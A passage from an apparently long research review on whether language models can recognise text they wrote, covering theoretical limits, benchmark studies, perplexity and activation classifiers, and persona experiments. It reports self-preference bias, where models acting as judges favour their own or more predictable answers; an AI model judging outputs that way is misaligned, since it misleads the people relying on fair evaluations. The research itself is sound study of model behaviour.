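Running time is an even bigger obstacle. The network in the proof goes through every possible continuation of k tokens so that it can reweight a passage while still producing one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^235 continuations of 50 tokens. Building in a distinguisher of single tokens takes much less computation, because the model only has to check each candidate for the next token. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that this takes a feasible amount of time.

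Some text is also much easier to check than to write. Cao and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A person can write such a sentence by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model given the product has to factor it, which is believed to be infeasible for large enough numbers. But anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, so a model could recognise a mistake that it had no practical way to avoid. The same probably applies to plot holes and broken arguments, though nobody has proved this.

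### How real models escape the argument

Real training falls short of the theorem's ideal because developers train on finite data, stop before the loss reaches its minimum, and mostly use transformers, which do a fixed amount of computation per token. Cao and Vempala leave open how much data their result would need. The evidence suggests that the shortfall matters. One of Dubois and colleagues' classifiers was 96% accurate on untruncated samples from Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1, an advantage of 0.92 on texts of about 375 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality, that requires a divergence of at least 0.0045 nats per token. But the theorem guarantees only that a model's text will match its training distribution, and the human texts came from a benchmark, so part of this divergence may be between the benchmark and the training data.

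A model may also be unable to represent the true distribution, in which case minimising the loss may not produce the least recognisable text. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues illustrate this by modelling people's ages as uniform between 0 and some maximum. The oldest living person was 119, so any lower maximum gives a real person zero probability and makes the loss infinite. But a maximum of 119 puts about 17% of people at 100 or older, which makes the samples easy to spot as fake. They attribute the problem to the weakness of the model family, and a more flexible one would not have it.

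Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct a similar conflict for sequences in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. In a version with 100 tokens, each token is the toss of a coin that is fair in 99% of contexts and always lands heads in the other 1%. The model has only one adjustable number to cover both. Setting it to zero makes the model exactly right in the common contexts, but log loss is lowest at the opposite extreme, because the loss adds up over all 100 tokens of the rare sequences. In the common contexts, the model then produces an average of 52.5 heads per 100 tosses instead of 50. A judge who counted heads would have an advantage of about 0.2 there, even though setting the number to zero would have made the model undetectable in 99% of contexts.

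Long outputs weaken the guarantee further. The definition of advantage assumes that the text before each window is real, but after the first few words of an output, a model is continuing its own text. Treating the whole output as a single window avoids this problem, but the bound weakens as the window length k grows. With a divergence of 0.0016 nats per token, the advantage is at most 0.2 over 50 tokens and at most 0.89 over 1,000. Beyond 1,250 tokens, the bound no longer limits the advantage.

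How fast the errors grow with length depends on whether the model can represent the true distribution of text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that if it can, the quality of whole generated sequences improves with more data at a rate that does not depend on their length. If it cannot, ordinary training can produce a model whose output gets worse with length. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) adds that the growth rate depends on how error is measured, so we cannot directly infer from these results how recognisable a text is.

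The argument fails under truncated sampling, even for a perfect predictor, because the program no longer samples from the distribution that training produced. Suppose the program uses top-p sampling at 0.9, and 5% of human tokens fall outside the set it keeps (the most possible would be 10%). Only about 8% of 50-token human passages would contain no excluded tokens, while the model's own passages would never contain any. A test that flags passages with no excluded tokens would therefore have an advantage of 0.92, using only the model's own probabilities. Sampling at low temperature leaves a similar trace, and G. and Lindsey found that a base model's predictions became more certain as it continued such text. This need not involve any notion of authorship, since unusually predictable text is likely to stay predictable and a good predictor's probabilities should reflect that.

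When developers post-train a model to imitate example responses, the argument still applies, but the distribution to match is now that of the examples. If another assistant wrote them, the model's text should become hard to tell from that assistant's. Training on preferences or rewards doesn't give the model a distribution to match. A distinguisher that separates the model's replies from human ones doesn't help raise the reward, so nothing in the training removes the difference. The model may also retain much of what it learned about human writing in pretraining. It would then have separate knowledge of human writing and of its own to compare, which a base model lacks.

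A model that has the information to recognise its own samples won't necessarily use it. G. and Lindsey suggest that a post-trained model could benefit from recognising its own output, for instance by becoming more decisive and so reducing the random noise that sampling adds to a reply. One objection is that in reinforcement learning the model normally writes all of the assistant's turns, so it can already identify its own text from the chat markers and would gain little from also recognising its style.

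Finally, the training data may contain machine-written text. If assistants wrote 5% of the documents, a perfect predictor would produce such documents 5% of the time, and no test could separate its samples from purely human text with an advantage above 0.05. But recognising assistants' text would help it predict. With 0.02 nats of evidence per token, as in the earlier example, a predictor that initially gave a 5% probability that an assistant wrote the document would raise it to about 74% after 200 tokens and adjust its predictions to match. If some of those documents also carry labels such as "written by ChatGPT", predicting the label is explicit recognition. The model would learn the style of earlier assistants this way, which its own post-trained version may or may not share.

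### Predictions for base and post-trained models

If the theory is right, base models should be poor at recognising their own short, untruncated samples when these follow a human opening. The remaining signal that separates the samples from human text should shrink as models predict better and grow as outputs get longer, and an outside classifier trained on labelled examples should detect it before the model does. With truncation or a low temperature, a base model should respond to how predictable the text is, but it should respond in much the same way to another model's text sampled with the same settings.

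If a base model reliably recognised its own short, plain samples, it would have information about human writing that it does not use when it predicts. This is most likely to happen with text that is easier to check than to write, such as arithmetic. Base models fail when researchers ask them to identify their own text, but this only weakly supports the theory because they are also bad at answering questions.

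The theory allows for post-trained models recognising their own text but doesn't guarantee it. They should be able to tell their own replies from human writing fairly easily, because the two differ so much, and this ability should appear or grow sharply during post-training. Telling their own replies from another assistant's should be harder, especially when both models learned from similar examples. The theory does not predict whether a model will report recognising its own text when asked, or act on that recognition without being prompted.

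## Can models say which texts they wrote?

The simplest test is to ask a model whether it wrote a text. Researchers have done this since 2023, with results ranging from chance to almost perfect accuracy. Much of this variation depends on whose text they compared with the model's own. Recent assistants are very good at telling machine text from human text, and the best of them can usually name the company behind a passage if it is one of the three largest developers. They find it much harder to tell their own text from that of an equally good model, and the evidence that they can do so is weak.

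### Early tests

People began asking models whether they had written a text soon after ChatGPT came out. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, the blogger n8programs recalls a professor at Texas A&M University who gave several students zeros because ChatGPT had said it wrote their papers. At the end of 2023, Caiado and Hahsler reported in *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models* that Google's Bard identified its own text with 94% accuracy and ChatGPT with 83%, while Claude seemed unable to identify its own.

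A later test casts doubt on those figures. In 2026 n8programs gave the models behind the early ChatGPT 100 passages, half of them human, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. GPT-3.5 scored 49% and GPT-4 scored 52%. Recognizing AI text is slightly different from recognizing one's own, but a model that failed this test had probably learned little about what machine text looks like.

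Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) included a more careful test in their Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of questions about what models know about themselves and their circumstances. A model continued the opening of a human text, then had to tell its own continuation from the real one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the results as mixed, though clearly above chance for some models. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small assistant, was one of the models that failed. But it did better than chance when Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested it on news summaries, so even in 2024 the result depended on the task.

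### Llama 3 and its own writing

Ackerman and Panickssery studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open assistant, and the base model it came from. They collected at least 1,000 texts from each of four datasets. Three contained summaries or short answers based on articles, and the fourth contained continuations from Laine and colleagues' dataset. In the paired test, the model was given its own text and someone else's, along with the source article and the writer's instructions, and had to pick the one it wrote. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order.

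At first, the assistant picked its own text over the human text in all four datasets, and over other models' text in three. After the researchers trimmed the texts to equal length, it could still tell its own writing from a person's, though usually less often. It mostly could no longer tell its own writing from other models', so length had accounted for much of its earlier success against them.

The base model failed the paired test. Before the trimming, it had also used length, but it attributed the longer text to the other writer, even though its own outputs were longer. The assistant used length correctly. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the assistant had learned during post-training what its own output is like. This is plausible, although a base model's failure on a direct question is only weak evidence for it.

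In the single test, the model received one text and answered "Yes" or "No". The researchers measured how often the probability of "Yes" was higher after the model's own text than after a person's text. A model that always answers "No" can still score above 50% this way if it gives "Yes" a slightly higher probability after its own texts. In the last column, the model received the text without the source or instructions.

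| Texts | Assistant | Base model | Assistant, text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News highlights | 57.2% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% | 40.6% |
| Answers about Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| Continuations of longer texts | 65.8% | 48.5% | 65.6% |

The assistant did no better than chance on the Wikipedia answers. On the one-sentence summaries, its score fell from 61% to 41% without the source article. A sentence of 20 to 30 words contains little style, so the assistant may have relied on which facts the writer had picked from the article. For the continuations, which ran to about 400 tokens, the missing context made no difference. On a fifth dataset, made up of answers to Quora questions, the assistant scored 62% from the text alone.

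The assistant would have identified its own text more often by picking the text with lower perplexity, a measure of surprise that can be calculated from the assistant's own probabilities. For the continuations, the perplexity of its own text was lower than that of the human text in 99% of pairs, and typically about a ninth as high. Yet the correlation between relative perplexity and the assistant's choices was −0.04 on these texts, and no higher than 0.16 in any comparison.

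Ackerman and Panickssery then searched the model's activations for a direction related to authorship. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and subtracted its average activations on the human texts from those on its own. When they added the resulting direction about halfway through the network, the model claimed to have written every text, including a news report on election lawsuits that it had otherwise credited to a journalist. When they subtracted it, the model denied writing any of them. Removing the direction altogether reduced its claims of authorship from about half of the texts to under 30% and had no effect on unrelated questions.

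These interventions changed the model's answers regardless of who had written the text, so they show that the direction controls claims of authorship, but not that those claims are accurate. The better evidence for recognition is that the model's own texts activated the direction more strongly, and that the model was more likely to claim texts that activated it more. But those correlations were only between about 0.11 and 0.14. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical, so the direction may partly track an assistant's typical tone.

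### Models that pick the best answer

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) compared models only with each other. Its test was based on the security questions banks use to check a caller's identity. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, each wrote 500 questions meant to help them recognise their own answers. All ten answered a sample of these questions without being told their purpose. Each model then saw a question with two, three or five of the answers, and had to pick its own. The researchers removed answers that named a model or a company, and collected more than 45,000 choices from each model.

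More options make the task harder, so the researchers needed a common scale to compare results. They assumed that the model gives each answer a random score with a standard deviation of 1, that its own answer scores X higher on average than the others, and that it picks the answer with the highest score. If X is 1, the model will pick its own answer 76% of the time from two options, 63% from three and 49% from five. All three figures represent the same ability, even though 49% would be about chance with two options.

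Some models picked their own answers more often than chance, and others less often. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. The models ranked each other's answers in roughly the same order, which resembled public leaderboards of model ability except for GPT-4's position. The pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer was better instead of which was the model's own. They conclude that the models were choosing the best answer regardless of which model wrote it.

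Some models scored over 90% on a few questions. The answers to these questions often contained a refusal, a stock opening or unusual formatting. No more than five models scored above 70% on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

### Models that rarely say yes

Those ten models are now obsolete. *Know Thyself* repeated the comparison in October 2025 with ten newer models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged each text twice, once to say whether the text was its own and once to name the author.

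On the yes-or-no question, average accuracy was 82% for the short texts and 72% for the long ones. Both figures are below the 90% that a model would get by always answering "no". GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered "yes". GLM answered "yes" for nearly half of the texts, and Gemini did so for most of the long ones.

Accuracy is hard to interpret when one answer is right much more often than the other. Suppose we ask three models whether they wrote each of 100 texts. The first always answers no and the second always answers yes. The third has some real ability, answering yes to half of its own texts and a quarter of the others. Each model's accuracy depends on how many of the texts it wrote.

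| Model's answers | 10 own texts | 50 own texts | 90 own texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "no" | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Always "yes" | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| "Yes" to half of its own and a quarter of the rest | 72.5% | 62.5% | 52.5% |

The model that always answers no can rank first or last depending on the mix of texts, although its answers contain no information. Researchers can avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on everyone else's. Balanced accuracy gives the figures in the middle column whatever the mix.

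With ten texts of its own, the third model in the table scores 72.5%, about the same as the average for the long texts in *Know Thyself*. An accuracy below 90% therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its own text. The study also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of the model's own texts that got a "yes". All ten models scored below 30%, but so would the third model, at 27%. These figures rule out strong recognition but are consistent with about as much as Ackerman and Panickssery found.

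The naming task gives stronger evidence of failure. The models named the right author 10% to 11% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. Between 94% and 98% of their answers were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. This bias lowers the score but doesn't explain all of the failure, because a model that correctly named the author of every text by the three GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4, and got every other text wrong, would have scored 40%.

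Some of the models' difficulty came from confusion about model names, including their own. In its reasoning about one text, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet. When the researchers asked the models who they were, nine always named the right family, but GLM answered "Claude" half of the time. The models' reasoning also linked good writing with GPT and Claude, which is the habit Davidson and colleagues had found, applied here to model brands.

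### Why the results disagree

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the contradictions by varying the test and keeping the models the same. Up to 21 models responded to 250 prompts asking for summaries, conversation, answers to safety-related questions or code. Each model then judged its own responses and other models', either in pairs or one at a time. The responses appeared either inside the user's message or as earlier replies by the assistant.

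Models were close to perfect at picking out their own text when the rival text came from a much weaker model, and fell below chance when it came from a stronger one. The researchers measured strength by each model's rating on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of responses. When models compared texts in pairs, those with high recognition scores on a task also mostly rated their own text as better on that task (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match).

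A model that only picks the better text should score 50% against an equally good rival. St. Amand and colleagues fitted a line for each model to estimate its accuracy in that case. With pairs in the user's message, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%, 17 of them by a statistically clear margin. With single texts, 19 of 23 did, most or all of them by a clear margin. Some recognition therefore seems to remain after accounting for quality. However, Arena ratings reflect human preferences, so they may not capture a model's preference for its own style. A model with such a preference would pick its own text as "better" without recognising it. When the researchers looked only at rivals within 20 rating points, some models still beat chance, but too few comparisons remained for a firm conclusion.

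Models generally scored higher on pairs than on single texts. A pair lets the model compare texts and rules out answering "no" every time, but it also makes it easy to choose by quality. For single texts, St. Amand and colleagues told the models that half of the texts were their own, and used balanced accuracy so that constant answers scored 50%. Median accuracy was lower when the texts appeared as the assistant's earlier replies. In the hardest version, with a single text in the assistant's turn, every model's estimated accuracy against an equal rival was within five percentage points of chance.

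The wording of a question can push models towards "yes" or "no". In *Know Thyself*, GPT-5's reasoning leaned towards "no" because it thought it shouldn't claim a text without being certain. Such caution makes less sense when the prompt says that half of the texts are the model's own. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns of the opposite bias in a related test, where models asked about tampering tend to say they detected it.

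The same behaviour can count as a failure when scored by the model's answers but a success when scored by its probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 4% after its own text and 2% after a person's. Ackerman and Panickssery's method counts this as correct, while a researcher who reads only the answers sees two denials. A model's activations can also differ in ways its answers don't reveal. *LLM Self-Recognition* found that classifiers can identify a model's own summaries from its activations, and *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that in 13 of 25 open models the activations distinguish messages in the model's own role.

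The order of the options adds noise. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tended to pick the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no order bias with two answers but a strong bias toward the last with three or five. Longer answers made these biases stronger. Showing each pair in both orders keeps the bias from raising the score, but the bias can still hide a model's ability to recognise its own text. A model that always picks the first option will score exactly 50%, even if its activations clearly distinguish the two texts.

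Training can bring out an ability that prompting doesn't. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models on about 100 labelled examples from each kind of task, and their accuracy generally rose in test formats they had not been trained on. This suggests that the texts differ enough for a model to tell them apart, and that some earlier failures occurred because the models had not learned which differences mattered.

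### Edited stories and AwarenessBench

In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had a model write a story, had another model (or sometimes the same one) change part of it, and then asked the first model to find the change. Across six leading models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied a good deal with which model wrote the story and which edited it. One model might easily find another's edits while the other struggled to find edits made by the first. Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

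A model can do this without recognizing its own writing, by finding the sentence that doesn't fit, as a reader who doesn't know who wrote the story often can. The results vary between pairs of models, which suggests that some pairs differ more in style than others. The test would show that the writer has an advantage only if other models looked for the same edits and did worse.

Models find it easier to tell their own text from human text, and the newer ones do fairly well. Li and colleagues adapted this task from the Situational Awareness Dataset for AwarenessBench and gave it to 18 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5. The task has 1,200 two-way questions, so guessing scores 50%. On most of the benchmark's tasks, the average model got between 22% and 46% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, which would be 61% to 73% accuracy on a two-way choice.

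In a pilot study, three people all scored 100% on this task, so Li and colleagues left it out of the main human test as too easy. Because the other text is human-written, a model can succeed by spotting the machine-written one, without recognizing its own writing. The gap between models and people therefore suggests that many of the models were still worse than people at telling machine text from human text.

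### The latest models as detectors

By 2026 the strongest models had closed that gap. On the 100 passages that defeated GPT-4, n8programs measured 71% for GPT-4.1 and 69% for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025. Newer GPT and Claude models passed 90% by early 2026. The models had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. (Pangram, the detector company, suggested the study and supplied the credits to run it.)

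Training data, as well as greater intelligence, could explain why newer models do better. When n8programs put four human and four machine passages with labels into the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52% to 85%. Since GPT-4 could learn the difference from so few examples, it had probably seen too little machine text in training. Its training data dates from before such text was common on the web. Newer models have probably read a great deal of it, which in theory should teach them to identify it.

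The largest test so far is by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave 72 models one text at a time, with no examples, and asked them to list the main clues, with quotations, before giving a verdict. The models judged separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). The remaining errors were mostly on human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, sometimes changing only about 2% of the words.

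Models now rarely mistake human text for machine-written text. On the full collection of more than 36,000 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, about the same as Pangram's detector. On news articles published after the models' release, it flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram classified as human, though a few of these may have been machine-written. n8programs found a higher rate of 4.6% for GPT-5.5, the best performer in that study, but on passages chosen because another model had already misclassified them twice.

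Since most of these texts came from public benchmarks, the models might have seen them in training. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories that were too new to be in the training data, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. They also replaced every year mentioned in 190 documents with 2026, in case the models were using dates as a clue. The verdicts of the three strong models they tested changed no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

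Naming a text's source is a step closer to self-recognition. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked models which company's model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were both right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A habit of naming famous companies could not produce this score, because the models still had to tell the three apart. A year earlier, the models in *Know Thyself* were close to chance, but they had the harder task of naming the exact model.

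The models were much worse at identifying texts from the other eight companies, with accuracy of at most 35%. They usually attributed text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, and text by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to GPT. This may be because the developers trained these models on Claude's and GPT's outputs. A Claude model that claimed every text it attributed to Anthropic would correctly claim nearly all of Claude's writing, but probably also much of Kimi's.

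A model can learn to recognise a company's style the way it learns a novelist's, by reading a lot of it. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 could name the human author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews that had never been public, and that its success depended on how familiar it was with the person. So when Opus 5.5 correctly attributes its own story to Anthropic, it may be recognising the style of earlier Claude models, without any special access to its own habits. In a small comparison consistent with this, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 both gave Sol's stories higher scores than Opus's, so neither model's scores seemed to depend much on whether it had written the story.

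## What signal does recognition rest on?

A model that correctly identifies its own text must be relying on some cue in the text or the prompt. The simplest candidate is predictability, which does seem to play a part. A model assigns a probability to every token it reads, so it could label text as its own whenever the text is easy to predict, without using any information about its own style. But several experiments show that predictability can't be the only cue, and nobody has yet traced how a model reaches its answer.

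An assistant's replies usually have low perplexity under the assistant itself, and models seem to favour low-perplexity text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that nearly all the models judging pairs of answers tended to pick the one with lower perplexity, whether or not it was their own, and that this tendency was stronger in models than in people.

Preferring a text is different from claiming to have written it, and predictability does not fully explain even the preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looks only at the quarter of texts that each judge found most predictable. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still averaged 1.48 on programming problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. Ackerman and Panickssery had already found that Llama-3-8B's answers about authorship barely followed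 perplexity, although perplexity would usually have been a better guide. G. and Lindsey suggest that both results can hold because a model's explicit reports seem to rely on a different internal process from its implicit reactions.

### Why perplexity needs the prompt

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder measured how well perplexity separates a model's own writing from a person's. Four small assistant models summarised 8,192 BBC news articles in a sentence or two each, and the researchers compared these summaries with the BBC's own. They calculated each summary's perplexity under the model being tested, once with the article and instructions as context and once without.

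They also trained a linear classifier for each model. It averages the model's activations at one layer over all the tokens in a summary, then takes a weighted sum of the averages, using learned weights. They trained each classifier on 80% of the summaries and tested it on the rest. The table gives the AUROC for both methods, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Classifier, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Classifier, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
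| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.323 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.479 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.523 |

Both methods are almost perfect when given the prompt. Removing it hardly changes the classifier's performance, but the perplexity method drops to about chance for the Llama models and well below chance for Ministral.

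The prompt matters because a short summary consists largely of facts. Suppose a summary has 30 tokens, and ten of them are names, places and numbers. A model with the article in its prompt can predict these easily, whoever wrote the summary. Without the article, each might have a surprisal of anywhere from 4 to 8 nats, depending on how obscure the story is, so the average over the whole summary can vary by 1.3 nats from one story to the next. If the model wrote the summary and its phrasing lowers the surprisal of the other 20 tokens by half a nat each, the average falls by only 0.33 nats, which is much less than the variation between stories.

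The first few tokens of a text add to the problem, because a model gives them very low probability when the topic isn't in its context. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) gives the extreme example of a completion that consisted only of the word "Silence" and scored 6.2 nats per token without its writing prompt. Removing the prompt probably weakens the advantage in phrasing too, because the instructions asked for one neutral sentence of a certain length, and without them the model is less likely to predict that style.

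Perplexity computed with the prompt also succeeds partly because of the sampling settings. Ardoin and colleagues generated the summaries at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, which makes a model's text more predictable to that model than plain sampling would.

Ministral's result is harder to explain, since the BBC's summaries were more predictable to the model than its own. Length can't be the reason, because an unfamiliar opening should make a shorter text less predictable on average, and the BBC's summaries were shorter, averaging 26 tokens to Ministral's 44. Ardoin and colleagues suspect that some of the BBC's text was in Ministral's training data.

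### What the activations contain

The classifier's accuracy doesn't come from a few obvious cues. When the researchers lowercased the text, removed punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B changed by less than half a percentage point. A classifier trained on technology news still reached 0.995 on entertainment news.

The signal appears at almost every depth of the network. For Llama-3.1-8B without the prompt, the first layer was the worst, but only 1.8 percentage points below the best. The first layer does little to combine words with their context, and averaging over tokens removes most of the information about their order, so what remains is close to a record of which words the summary contains. Much of the signal may therefore lie in vocabulary, which a classifier could also learn from the text alone. The only baseline in this experiment was perplexity,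 so the results don't show that a classifier using activations is better than one using the text.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes classifiers that, using only the text, learned to tell several models' responses apart. They still succeeded after another model had paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese. Summarising the responses reduced accuracy by more than 38%, though it stayed well above chance. So models differ recognisably in what they include as well as in how they phrase it.

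The model may not use these traces, even if its activations carry them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. One way to check is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites experiments of this kind in which a classifier's accuracy at detecting information was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

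The gap between the classifier and the model's own answers looks very wide here. Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of one of these models, scored only 61% in Ackerman and Panickssery's test on one-sentence BBC summaries, even when given the article. The classifier reached 0.992 on similar summaries without the article. The two scores are calculated slightly differently, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. Small assistants evidently contain much information about authorship that they don't use when asked who wrote a text.

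It is also unclear whether this information concerns the model itself or machine text in general. Ardoin and colleagues always trained the classifier to separate one model's text from human text. They then tested it on summaries by a different model, still processing them with the original one. The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was 98.0% accurate on Llama's own summaries and 98.7% accurate on Ministral's, so it was detecting something the two models share. The classifier for Ministral fell from 99.9% on its own summaries to between 77% and 81% on those of the Llama models, so it relied partly on traits that Llama's text lacks. One of these may have been the greater length of Ministral's summaries.

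For Llama, at least, "self-recognition" is therefore too strong a name for the result.

### A signature added on purpose

Two copies of the same model write alike, so no natural trace distinguishes their text. Ardoin and colleagues create an artificial trace by adding a fixed list of random numbers, nearly all of them zero, to a copy's activations at a middle layer while it writes. This slightly changes its choice of words. When an unaltered copy later reads the text, its activations shift in the direction of the same list.

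The researchers used two such lists and trained a small neural network classifier to identify which list was used to generate each text of up to 512 tokens. Its F1 score was at least 99% for the two 8-billion-parameter models and between 84% and 96% for the smaller ones. The signature mostly disappeared in text from a different kind of model. Classifiers trained on Llama and tested on Ministral scored 51% to 65%.

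A signature could help a developer trace a text to one deployment of a model. But people have to insert the signature and train a detector to find it, so it is not evidence that a model recognises its own text unaided.

### Predictable text that the model disowns

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it or someone else had written them. He recorded the probability the model gave to the answer "Me", averaged over about 30 texts from each source.

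The model's average for its own summaries was 0.85 to 0.88 at temperatures up to 1. For human summaries it was near zero, although it was 0.16 in a separate set of 20. The model was about as likely to claim summaries by its own base model as it was to claim its own. G. takes this to mean that the model recognised the base model's summaries as something it could have written. If so, the model is judging whether a text broadly resembles its own writing, which is a looser test than whether it produced that text.

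Predictability can explain some of this. At temperatures of 2.5 and above, where sampled text becomes very hard to predict, the model stopped labelling its own summaries as its own. But G. also tested famous passages that the model had memorised, such as lines from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence. The model could predict these with great confidence, yet it labelled nearly all of them as not its own. If it were labelling any easily predicted text as its own, it would have done the opposite.

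These passages are an unusual case because the model probably knew who had written them, which is a good reason to answer that it hadn't. They were also clearly not news summaries. The result rules out predictability as the whole explanation, but predictability could still guide the model's answers about unfamiliar text, whose author it doesn't know.

### Recognition across personas

A language model can write in many voices. Anthropic compares it to an actor or author who can play many characters, including the assistant that users talk to. G. used this flexibility to test what the model's idea of "me" depends on. He had the model summarise 30 articles under each of 22 prompts that told it to be a character such as a pirate, a librarian, a dragon or Shakespeare. He then asked it about authorship under each of the same prompts and as the ordinary Assistant, for 23 readers in all.

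The result is a claim rate for every combination of reader and writer. Each persona claimed its own summaries more often than any other persona did, at an average rate of 0.78. The Assistant's claim rate was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. Plain personas, such as the librarian and the professor, generally claimed each other's text, and colourful personas often claimed each other's, but personas in one group rarely claimed text from the other.

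When the model reads as the Assistant, two measurements predict the claim rate well. The first is the entropy gap, which is the model's average entropy while it reads a persona's text as the Assistant minus its average entropy while it reads the same text as that persona. The second is the distance between the model's average activations under the persona's prompt and under the Assistant's prompt. Across the 22 personas, the claim rate correlated at −0.81 with the entropy gap and −0.88 with the distance. The two measurements correlated at 0.66 with each other.

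These correlations are strong, but the personas differ mainly in how far they are from an ordinary assistant. A pirate's summary is both hard for the Assistant to predict and full of pirate talk. Any measure that tracks how colourful a persona is would predict the claims, so the correlations can't show whether the model responds to the entropy, the style or both.

### A likelihood-ratio test against the Assistant

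Among the colourful personas, the claims are often lopsided. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries at a rate of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's at only 0.30. The entropy gap between reader and writer does not predict this pattern. G. found that a better predictor is how much lower the model's entropy is when it reads the text as the persona rather than as the Assistant.

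He proposes that the model performs a kind of likelihood-ratio test. To decide whether it wrote a text, a persona compares the text's probability under its own voice with its probability under the Assistant's. It doesn't use the real writer's voice for comparison, because it has no information about who that writer is.

Suppose the dragon's summary is 20 tokens long, and its average surprise is 1.2 nats per token under the dragon prompt, 2.0 under the pirate prompt and 2.2 under the Assistant prompt. The surprise is 0.2 nats per token lower under the pirate prompt than under the Assistant prompt, or 4 nats in total, which gives odds of 55 to 1 (e^4) in favor of the pirate. If the two were equally likely authors to begin with, the pirate should claim the summary with 98% probability. If the comparison were with the dragon instead, the pirate should disclaim it, because the total surprise is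 16 nats lower under the dragon prompt than under the pirate prompt.

The same rule can produce the lopsided result. If the pirate's summary has an average surprise of 2.25 nats under the dragon prompt and 2.2 under the Assistant prompt, the total is −1 nat, and the dragon should claim it with a probability of only 27%. (These figures are made up to illustrate the rule.)

The Assistant is a plausible reference point because post-training shapes it more than any other character. G. suggests that a persona prompt shifts the model away from the Assistant in a particular direction, so that the Assistant remains accessible while other personas do not. Other research on personas fits this idea. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that, in several models, personas' activations differ mainly along a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), internal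 features that produce the Assistant's typical traits were active 82% of the time in the Assistant's own replies and still 57% of the time during role-play.

G. also tried 22 other personas as the reference point. The Assistant ranked among the top three of the 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive readers, but between 15th and 22nd for the readers most like it. A simple rule chooses a predictor based on a reader's distance from the Assistant. For readers left out of the fitting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual claim rates, which is useful but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

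The explanation is weakest in the case that matters most, an ordinary assistant judging ordinary text. The Assistant can't use itself as the comparison model, because the ratio would always be 1. G. tried the base model instead, but it also did poorly. The entropy gap does predict the Assistant's claims, but calculating it requires the model's entropy under the writer's prompt. G. says the Assistant has no ready way to obtain that.

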